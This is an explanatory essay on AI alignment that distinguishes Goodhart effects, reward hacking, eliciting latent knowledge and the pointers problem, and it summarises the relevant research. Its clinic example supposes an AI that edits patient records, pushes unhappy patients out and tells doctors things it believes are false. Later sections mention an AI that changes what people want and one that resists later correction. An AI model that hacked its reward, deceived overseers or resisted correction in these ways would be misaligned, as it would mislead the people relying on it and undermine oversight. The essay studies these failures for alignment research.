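# How the pointers problem differs from Goodhart effects, reward hacking and eliciting latent knowledge

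## What are the four problems, in brief?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its literature concerns one broad kind of failure, in which a system does well on every measure its designers check but does not produce the outcome they wanted. Researchers discuss such failures under four names: Goodhart effects, reward hacking, eliciting latent knowledge and the pointers problem. The names arose separately, the first in central banking in the 1970s and the others among AI researchers between 2016 and 2021. Their examples are so similar that people often treat the four as one problem.

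### Some vocabulary

Many AI systems learn from a reward. After the system acts, a program gives it a number, and training makes whatever the system did before a high number more likely. Dog training works in roughly the same way. The owner says "sit", the dog lowers itself, and the owner gives it a biscuit. The biscuit reinforces whatever the dog did just before, which may be a sit or a half-crouch that the owner didn't look at closely.

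Optimisation is the search through possible actions for one that scores higher. A navigation app optimises when it compares routes and keeps the quickest. A light search of three main roads will probably find a good route, but a heavy search of every back street in the city will eventually find one that looks quick only because the map has a mistake.

The target is what people actually want. Often nobody can measure it cheaply, or at all, so designers train or select on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. A school wants its pupils to understand algebra, and it sets an exam: understanding is the target and the exam mark is the proxy. (The popular slogan that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target uses the word the other way round. In the slogan, the "target" is the exam mark.)

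People and AI systems both predict what will happen using a world model, a set of variables and the relations between them. Someone who sees a wet street in the morning and takes an umbrella has used one. The wet street is an observed variable. The rain that fell overnight is a latent variable, because the person inferred it without seeing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what people think about is latent. Even a tree is latent, since only light reaches the eye and the mind infers the tree. Another person's happiness is also latent, because others can see a smile but must guess at the feeling behind it. They still care about the feeling itself, not their guess. In one of Wentworth's examples, a person went missing ten years ago. Someone who knew that person can hope they are living happily somewhere without ever finding out.

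An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model treats as existing. A gardener's ontology contains weeds. A botanist's model of the same flower bed could include every species and predict next year's growth better than the gardener can, but have no entry for weeds, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wanted to grow. An ontology mismatch occurs when there is no simple match between the variables of two world models. An ontology can also contain things that do not exist. Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and wonders what a helpful AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts.

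### One clinic, four problems

Suppose a clinic gives an AI system the sole job of reducing depression among its patients. The system recommends treatments, sends patients exercises and messages, and keeps their records. Every month the patients fill in a questionnaire about their mood, sleep and appetite, and the system gets more reward for lower depression scores. After a year, the scores are much lower. The patients may have recovered, but there are also worse possible explanations for the drop.

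One problem is that the patients have learned to give answers that lower their scores. The system tried many exercises and kept the ones that brought scores down, and some of those teach people to describe a bad week in cheerful terms. The questionnaire score moved with how people felt until the system began optimising for it. Now that relationship is weaker or gone, and further optimisation widens the gap between the two. This is a Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define as optimisation causing a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for that goal. It can happen without anyone in the clinic lying, because the patients may sincerely think they are answering the questions as they should.

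The system might instead edit the records. It has permission to correct typing errors, and lowering a score in the database earns the same reward as a score that falls because a patient got better. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward without achieving the goal the designers meant the reward to track. It is also reward tampering, a kind of reward hacking in which the system alters the process that produces its reward. A system can hack its reward without tampering, such as by nudging the unhappiest patients to leave the clinic before the next questionnaire.

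In the next explanation, the system gives the doctors a false answer. Part of the system predicts what will happen to each patient, such as return visits and days off work, and it predicts well because its world model represents the patients as no better than they were a year ago. But when a doctor asks whether these patients are less depressed, the system answers yes. Its training rewarded answers that doctors accepted, and a doctor who has just looked at the falling scores would accept a yes. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including what people cannot check. The false yes is a result a clinic may get while this problem is unsolved. "Believes" here refers to what the system's predictions are based on and does not imply consciousness. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) puts "knows"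 in quotation marks when it introduces the idea.

Now suppose that none of this has happened. The patients answer candidly, the records are accurate, and the system tells the doctors everything it predicts. It reports that patients sleep better, brood less and see fewer friends than before, and that their appetite has not changed. Is depression lower? The doctors talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes the symptoms. Some psychologists doubt that a single condition exists and think the symptoms cause one another, as when bad sleep causes worry and worry disrupts sleep. If the system's world model represents the symptoms this way, it may track each one in detail and contain no variable for depression. Then nobody can say whether "depression" names one thing that could be lower. The pointers problem is the problem of saying what, if anything, in the world or in another world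 model corresponds to the latent variables a person values. The answer may be "nothing", as it presumably is for ghosts. Something clearly does correspond to trees, and depression could turn out either way.

### Where the names come from

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in past statistics tends to break down once the authorities try to use it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains the remark with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict weddings or births. Steele stresses that such a correlation can be real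 and still depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. They also complain that writers have used "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning has become ambiguous, which is one reason to speak of a Goodhart effect and define it.

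Reward hacking became a named research problem in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) listed it among five practical problems for people who build machine learning systems. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. The paper also describes a real case, in which an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Earlier theorists had studied wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, and the paper presents reward hacking as a generalisation of it.

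The word "pointers" comes from Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Demski used it in the post "Stable Pointers to Value", dated 2017 in the reference list of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. That post and its sequel, "Stable Pointers to Value II" (2018), deal with how to point a learning system robustly at what people want, and much of the discussion is about systems that fool themselves or manipulate whoever gives them feedback. Wentworth adopted the name in 2020 and shifted the focus to latent variables. If people value things that exist as variables in their own picture of the world, what do those variables point to? Wentworth wasn't completely sure at the time that this was Demski's problem, but Demski replied in the comments that it was, and that the new framing brought it out better.

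ELK is the newest of the four names. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, introduced it in December 2021 in a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues write that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years, and they describe their own contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches to it and why it seems hard.

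### Why people run them together

In the clinic, all four problems could produce the same chart of falling scores. In the first three cases, something looks good but isn't. In the last, it looks good and nobody can say whether it is. A doctor who sees only the chart can't tell a Goodhart effect from an edited database. The failures can also occur together. For example, patients may have learned which answers count as improvement while the system reports to the doctors that treatment is working.

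The standard examples don't help distinguish the four problems, because they are nearly the same. In each, a person approves of a picture but would not approve of the world behind it. The authors draw different lessons from these examples, but the examples are much easier to remember than the lessons. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that closes its eyes. Demski describes an AI that is supposed to build bridges but plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The ELK report describes a system that tampers with cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really going on. Wentworth opens with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks one world as highly as the others, although a genocide is under way there in a place the pictures don't cover.

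The definitions also overlap. Amodei and colleagues list six ways reward hacking can arise, including Goodhart's law and a system tampering with its own reward, so in their usage a Goodhart effect can be a cause of reward hacking. When ARC announced the ELK report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is close to Wentworth's statement of the pointers problem, which also concerns what the variables in one world model correspond to in another. Zarncke (2026), in *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, puts ELK and the pointers problem under one heading, value learning, and Goodhart under its own. A newcomer who learned the field from that list would have little reason to look for a difference between ELK and the pointers problem.

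## What is the pointers problem?

An AI trying to help a person would face the pointers problem even if that person reasoned perfectly. Discussions of human values often start from people's biases and inconsistencies. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth instead imagines someone who always makes the best choice available, given what they believe and want.

### A person who maximises expected utility

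The imagined person has a world model, which consists of a set of variables, X, and the causal links between them. A utility function, u, gives a number to each possible state of those variables, with higher numbers for states the person likes better. One of the variables is the person's own action, A. The person picks the action x that gives the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(A = x)]

E stands for expectation, the average of u over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The word "do" means that the action is taken, not just observed. Seeing a neighbour carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but handing the neighbour an umbrella doesn't make rain more likely.

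Suppose Ana's friend has had bad news, and Ana can either phone or send a card. Her utility is 1 if the friend feels less lonely tonight and 0 if not. In her world model, a call has a 70% chance of making the friend feel less lonely and a card has a 40% chance, so the expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and she phones. The friend's voice grows steadier as they talk, and Ana raises her estimate for the call to 80%. Her actual utility is still either 0 or 1, and she may never learn which.

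All of these percentages come from Ana's own model. Wentworth argues that they must, because her utility function takes that model's variables as its inputs and makes no sense without them. The most important input here is her friend's loneliness, which is a latent variable. If Ana cared only about her estimate of it, a pill that made her feel sure of her friend's recovery would do as well as the call.

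Wentworth came to this point partly through economics, as he explained when reassessing the post for the *2020 Review*, in which members of the forum LessWrong look back at old posts. Economists who study incentives know that people sometimes can't tell what happened even in hindsight. If you paid a company to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system, you would care whether your name was on it, but you would probably never find out if someone left it off at the last minute. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't require that anyone ever learn the actual utility.

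The person also never works out most of what they value. Suppose u is a sum with one term for each person in the world, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, and a decision affects only the third person. The decision-maker only needs to compare f(X₃) under each option. Ana can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without thinking about that stranger, because nothing she does has a predictable effect there. Wentworth calls this lazy evaluation, a programming term for calculating values only when they are needed. It lets a program define an endless list and still run on a small computer.

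It follows that Ana's choices reveal little about her values. They can't show how much she cares about people she will never affect. They can't even show that she cares about latent variables at all. To see why, let o be everything Ana will ever observe, and define a new utility function

v(o, x) = E[u(X) | o, do(A = x)]

The function v is Ana's average utility given what she sees and does, and none of its inputs are latent variables. Someone who maximised the expectation of v would make the same choices as Ana in every situation, but would care only about phone calls that sound a certain way. This difference is harmless while Ana is the one acting. But an AI that could imitate her friend's voice might score very highly on v without helping the friend at all.

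### The dilemma for an AI that tries to help

To maximise Ana's utility, an AI would need a world model that predicts the results of its actions. It could use Ana's model, where her utility function makes sense, but that model may predict badly and may be unable to represent some of the things the AI can do. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world.

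The AI could instead use its own model, which predicts better, but then it may have nothing to put into Ana's utility function. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who believes in ghosts. If the AI's model contains no ghosts, the part of the believer's utility function that depends on them has no input, and reassuring the believer that the ghosts are happy won't help. Wentworth says it is a type error to talk about values "actually being satisfied" outside the model that gives them meaning. In programming, a type error means applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word.

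Wentworth thinks that describing the world in complete physical detail would not help. What happens to trees and people depends on what happens to particles, but nobody's values are about particles, and people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. A list of every particle's position would not specify which arrangements count as a friend who feels less lonely.

Wentworth's full definition of the pointers problem consists of two questions. The first is which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to a person's latent variables. The second is what "correspond" means, in terms exact enough to turn into an objective for an AI.

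The phrase "functions of which variables" allows for matches that aren't one to one. A model that tracks every molecule in a room may have no variable called temperature, yet anyone can calculate the temperature from how fast the molecules move. "If any" allows for variables that correspond to nothing real, such as ghosts. Physicists have settled what "correspond" means for temperature, but nobody has done so for loneliness. Wentworth offers trees as a hint. The same pattern turns up in many places on Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about the next, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice it. Perhaps a latent variable corresponds to something when it picks out a pattern that helps with prediction, but that is still far from a definition. Until someone supplies one, Wentworth argues, it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values,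 which would be like learning to imitate a text-search program without ever having access to text.

A concept that refers to nothing, such as a ghost, is only one way for a pointer to fail. Wentworth made this point in reply to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had read the pointers problem partly as a problem about things that don't exist. Ngo had also objected in the comments that a very capable AI will surely understand what people mean by their words. An AI's model may well contain a variable that matches "lonely", but designers would still need to find out which variable it is, or have some other way to pick it out, before they could build an AI that acts on it. With a system that obeys any English command, they would have to word the command so that it covers everything that matters, while with one they can change only by editing its internal parts, they would have to find the right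 parts. Wentworth doesn't count making the system follow a correct specification as part of the pointers problem.

### The same problem inside a single agent

Nearly ten years earlier, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described a similar problem that involves only one agent. Programmers write the agent's goal in terms of its ontology. The agent then learns more and adopts a better ontology, in which the goal may have no clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. When the agent moves to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them.

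One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for much the same reason that Ana would reject the pill. People who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

De Blanc instead looks for a map, φ, from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. If U is the utility function on old states, the agent can evaluate a new state by applying φ and then U. The map may give probabilities for several old states. To find a good map, de Blanc adds a second one in the other direction and searches for the pair that lets each model stand in for the other as closely as possible. For example, if the agent predicts the effect of a step to the left, it should get nearly the same answer whether it works directly in the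 new ontology or translates its present state into the old one, makes the prediction there and translates back. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

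The result is encouraging for corridors but less so for the middle position, because translating the middle into the old ontology and back returns the middle only about 28% of the time. That does no harm here, since the agent doesn't care about the middle, but it would matter if the agent's goal had been about the one thing the old ontology couldn't represent. The search also returns its best map even if that map is bad, so its output alone doesn't show when nothing corresponds. De Blanc presented the method as a starting point, noted that it was too slow for large ontologies, and suggested that researchers find out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

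A LessWrong reviewer of Wentworth's post thought its question was important but "not that novel", and pointed to de Blanc. The reviewer was right about the resemblance, since both Wentworth and de Blanc ask what happens to a utility function when the model it is based on changes. But de Blanc's agent has full access to both models, while an AI helping Ana can't look inside her head, and she can't easily look inside the AI.

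The reviewer also thought the puzzle might dissolve once learning, which Wentworth had left out, was taken into account. On this view, it is misleading to give people one fixed world model because they learn. The reviewer instead proposed that a person has a loose basic ontology and many detailed hypotheses, each with its own map back to the basic ontology. Utility applies to the basic ontology, so the person can evaluate any hypothesis they come to believe. This is de Blanc's construction again, except that the maps are there from the start and don't have to be found during a crisis. It works if the person's basic ontology is loose enough to fit the truth, but it wouldn't help someone whose basic ontology contains ghosts if no true hypothesis has anything to map onto them.

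### Demski's list

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) tries to separate several related problems that he thought readers of Wentworth's post were confusing. He lists five, preceded by Goodhart's law as number zero because he treats it as a background assumption rather than part of the pointers problem. Small errors in pointing to human values would hardly matter if a rough approximation of those values were good enough to optimise, but according to Goodhart's law, it almost never is.

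Demski calls one of the five the amplified values problem. People can't judge a whole possible world, only a summary of it, so they may approve of a world they would hate if they saw the rest, as with the genocide that Wentworth's pictures don't show. It would be better to go by the judgement they would reach with more time and brainpower, but it is hard to say what that judgement is. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each plan in front of a person and raise every objection they can find. This relies on Stuart Armstrong's unproven hypothesis that any truly terrible world has some flaw that people could understand if someone described it to them.

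The compressed pointer problem is how to aim a system at human values before it knows what they are. A letter addressed to "the occupier, 12 Mill Lane" reaches the right person even if the sender knows nothing about them. Similarly, a designer might give an AI the short goal of helping people get what they want, and leave it to learn the many things they want. Training the AI then requires a score for how well it is learning, and someone has to decide what that score measures.

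Short goals like this carry a risk, which Demski lists separately as wireheading and human manipulation. An AI with the goal of giving people what they want can succeed by changing what they want. One possible remedy is for the AI to serve people's current wishes, so that it gains nothing by changing their later ones. But people's wishes change, so the AI would keep switching plans. An AI that always served the wishes people had when it was switched on would be steadier, but it might resist later attempts to correct it.

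The remaining two problems are identifiability and ontology mismatch. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about the amplified values problem.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of data could single out the right answer. Ana's case showed one limit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a more damaging limit for people who, unlike Ana, make mistakes.

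A person can be modelled by a policy, which lists what the person does in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and bad habits. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot tell from it alone which R and p produced it, because any reward function fits any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner. Suppose Leo eats chocolate whenever someone offers it. He may like chocolate and choose well, hate it and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing and eat from habit.

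Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Take the correct pair, p and R. Reverse the reward, so that the person wants the opposite of what they really want, and reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel out, and the behaviour is the same. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. Simplicity therefore can't separate a person's values from their exact negative. (Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct answer happened to be very short, so the proof assumes that the language is a reasonable one.)

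They also argue that some absurd pairs are simpler than the correct one. An observer could suppose that people want to do whatever they do. Nobody would then make mistakes, and a man who locks himself out of his house must have wanted to. A description that separates real wishes from errors has to include many facts about human bias. This argument is a conjecture, because they have no formal account of which descriptions are reasonable, but the result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

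People can guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI can't learn these by observing behaviour, so its designers would have to build them in.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the result and looked for extra information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behaviour from tasks where the reward is already known, so that it can infer rewards elsewhere. Known wants can also be used to infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers could infer what professional tennis players believed about their serves because they could safely assume the players wanted to win. But both methods depend on cases where someone already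 knows what people want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks over time, behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but not how the other options rank. Behaviour reveals more under stronger assumptions, such as that a person makes a bad choice less often the worse it is, but this also assumes the person can estimate exactly how good each option is.

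Identifiability and ontology mismatch are separate problems. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the person's environment perfectly and describes it with the same list of situations the person uses, so there is no mismatch, but the observer still can't determine the person's values. If Ana handed over her utility function in writing, that would solve the identifiability problem, but an AI whose model had no variable for loneliness still couldn't use the function.

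### When the helper's model has no such variable

Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression, which the clinic's last difficulty was based on. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. One model links every symptom directly to every other, which takes ten links. Another adds a hidden, or latent, variable called depression and links it to each symptom, which takes only five. The second model is easier to keep in mind, which is a good practical reason to use it. But taking it literally means believing in one more fact about the world than someone who uses the first model. People may adopt a latent variable because it is convenient and then come to care about it for its own sake.

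An AI that models the links directly could in principle treat depression better than people can. Demski warns against having it adopt people's cruder model, which would lead it to treat patients badly, and against having it try to make people believe that depression is cured, which they don't want.

Demski's own suggestion starts from the way people trust experts. Imagine a psychiatrist, also trained in research psychology and philosophy, who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might trust this person's judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even if you couldn't follow the theory. In the same way, people could judge whether an AI's estimates of something they care about track the truth as they understand it. If the designers only required the AI's estimates to agree with people's estimates, the AI could meet the requirement by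 fooling them. The suggestion doesn't need a neat translation between people's model of the world and the AI's, but it depends on people being good judges of whom to trust.

### Can't people just update?

There is an easy reply to the ghosts example. A person who doesn't believe in ghosts can still want them to be happy if they exist, and this poses no problem. A person who does believe in ghosts can change their mind. They are already disposed to react in some way to learning that there are none, and an AI that knew them well could predict that reaction and act on it. Most of what they care about, such as keeping their family safe, has nothing to do with ghosts anyway.

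Demski accepts much of this but changes the example. Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is why you are honest, work hard and don't murder your relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. An AI might predict what you would come to believe and do. But as you are now, you might not trust that reaction. You might want time and help to think it through, and you wouldn't want an AI to treat your first response as a discovery of your true values.

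This answer seems right, but if it is, the ghosts example, as Wentworth tells it, isn't much of a difficulty for someone who would update calmly. The remaining difficulty is that what a person would come to want may differ from what they would now endorse coming to want. How often that matters depends on how many human concepts a better model of the world would disrupt. Demski worries that almost nothing people value would appear in a fundamental description of reality. One commenter replied that people can want more tables even if tables aren't fundamental. Demski agreed, and said that the danger lies in AI designs that replace people's concepts with the AI's. On that view, an AI should start from human concepts and improve them only in ways people would endorse. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to check which improvements people would endorse.

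### Patterns that have to exist

By January 2025 Wentworth was explaining the problem with an example about hens. A farmer wants the newest hen to be third in the pecking order. This goal makes sense only because hens form a roughly linear order, in which each hen pecks those below it. If they pecked one another in circles, no hen could be third. Most goals depend on a pattern like this, and whether the pattern exists is a fact about the world that people can investigate.

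Wentworth still regards it as an open question what kind of thing a goal is about, and still sees the pointers problem as central to it. But the later account is more reassuring about cases like depression. Just as a theory of molecules doesn't show that temperature isn't real, an AI that tracks each symptom separately doesn't show that depression isn't real. The test is whether the symptoms occur together consistently enough for one variable to summarise them, and a few exceptions don't matter. If the pattern turns out not to exist, the farmer can try to create it, or can ask why the hen's rank mattered in the first place. A believer in ghosts might ask the same about pleasing the ancestors, which is roughly the kind of reflection Demski thinks they would need help with.

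"A person's values" may depend on a pattern too. One commenter on the 2020 post compared human values to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the true one. Likewise, there may be many reasonable ways to describe what a person wants, with no fact about which is correct. Wentworth replied that engineers can describe a robot as a set of circuits or as a program, and may see different goals in it at each level, yet "the utility function I wrote into it" still refers to one definite thing. That answers the question for robots, but nobody wrote a utility function into people. In 2025 Wentworth proposed that the human brain treats its feelings of reward as evidence about what is valuable, and that a person's values are what this evidence is about. Wentworth added that if brains don't work at least roughly like this, it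 probably makes no sense to talk about a person's values the way alignment researchers usually do.

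## What does Goodhart's law assume about the target?

Stating Goodhart's law mathematically requires two functions that assign numbers to outcomes, V for the target and U for the proxy. Both must take the same outcomes, because the law describes what happens to V when someone picks an outcome for its high U. Formal definitions of reward hacking start from a similar pair. V must exist, even if nobody knows it. The pointers problem is the question of whether it does.

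Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "regulator" who wants to steer a system that can be in many states. The goal and the metric each assign a number to every state. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on the goal directly, so they choose a cutoff and allow only those states whose metric is above it. In the clinic, this would mean that each possible condition of the patients comes with a definite level of depression, which the questionnaire measures with some error. The questionnaire can be a poor measure of that level only if the level exists.

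### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant had sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds in an earlier post, and the joint paper adds simple models and subtypes.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The pupil with the highest mark in a large exam probably knows the subject well, but was probably also lucky with the questions, so the mark overstates what the pupil knows. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind because it affects every inexact measure.

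Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in extreme ones. People may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they saw, or the rule may have been correct only in ordinary conditions. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

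In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the target. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' marks can raise the marks without teaching the pupils anything. This can happen even to someone who understands every relationship involved. A company may measure the wind at a site correctly and then build so many windmills that they slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The model of adversarial Goodhart gives the second agent a goal and a metric too, but both agents' goals and metrics are still functions of the same set of states.

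### The best of 1,000

The regressional kind is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, a reader scores each one, and the publisher prints the one with the highest score. Let V be a manuscript's quality, X the reader's error, and U = V + X the score. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

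The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. Each score is the sum of two independent quantities, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1. The winning score is therefore about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58 on average.

How much of that is quality? When both quantities are normal with an average of 0, the expected quality of a manuscript with score u is

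E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here both variances are 1, so half of any score is quality on average, and the winner's expected quality is 2.29. A publisher who could see quality directly would get 3.24.

The reader's error has therefore lowered the winner's quality by about 0.95, and the winning score is too high by 2.29. The publisher has still done much better than by choosing at random, which would give an expected quality of 0. With a million manuscripts, the winning score rises to about 6.88 and the winner's quality to 3.44. The gap between score and quality has grown, so this is a Goodhart effect, but the publisher is still better off for the extra reading.

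### When errors can be enormous

Now suppose the reader sometimes makes huge errors, perhaps by typing extra zeros. For any x above 1, the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², so one error in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. Among 1,000 manuscripts, the largest error is typically around 30, while the best manuscript's quality is only about 3.24. The manuscript with the largest error nearly always gets the highest score, so a top score is almost no evidence of quality. The winner's expected quality is below 0.1 with 1,000 manuscripts and below 0.003 with a million, so reading the extra manuscripts makes the choice worse.

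An error like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the result, assuming that V and X are independent and that X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V. If only outcomes with U above a cutoff are accepted, their expected V falls back to the average over all outcomes as the cutoff rises. If X has a thin enough tail and V has no upper limit, their expected V instead rises without limit.

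This matters for how companies train chatbots. They often use a reward model, a second AI system that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on it. They know the reward model makes mistakes, so they usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from its earlier behaviour. They usually measure drift with the KL divergence, which is zero if the trained chatbot gives each possible answer with the same probability as the original, and grows as those probabilities become more different.

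Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error. Suppose some worthless answers earn a reward of t by mistake, and the chatbot gives one of them with probability c/t. These answers add about c to the average reward, however large t is. As t grows, the chatbot gives them less often, and because the error is heavy-tailed, they weren't extremely rare to begin with, so the penalty shrinks towards zero. A chatbot could therefore behave almost as before, earn an enormous average reward and be no more useful.

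Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models make errors like this. One model's scores for 16,000 short passages generated by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. A search for strings of text with unusually high scores found only modestly high scores. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. Overall, the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. Their reassuring theorems also assume that the error is independent of V, and they think it probably isn't in practice.

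Even where heavy tails exist, training may not find the chatbots that exploit them. A designer can also rule out this failure by capping the reward. In the publisher's case, a cap would catch the extra zeros, but choosing one that preserves real differences in quality would require some idea of how good a manuscript can be.

### Measuring the gap

The publisher's example defines V. An experiment also needs V, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it accurately is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using an AI system as the target. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as the truth, and called it the "gold" model.

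Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two ways of optimising a language model's answers against a proxy reward model. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. For both methods, the paper measures the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 corresponds to a d of about 2.4, and best-of-60,000 to about 3.2.

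In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These curves fitted the gold score R well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly it starts to do harm. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the score returns to its starting value, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

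Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Noise like the publisher's can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with normally distributed, independent error, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected V. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation will eventually produce answers that are far too long. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because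 they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

The design makes a Goodhart effect measurable by leaving no doubt about the target. V is a program that gives a number to any answer, and what the number refers to is never in question. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that people who label answers may choose one that only appears to be what they want, and the experiment doesn't capture that mismatch. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann on the more philosophical side of this difficulty.

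Later studies extended the measurements but still used a model as the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged whether an answer was better than a human-written one.

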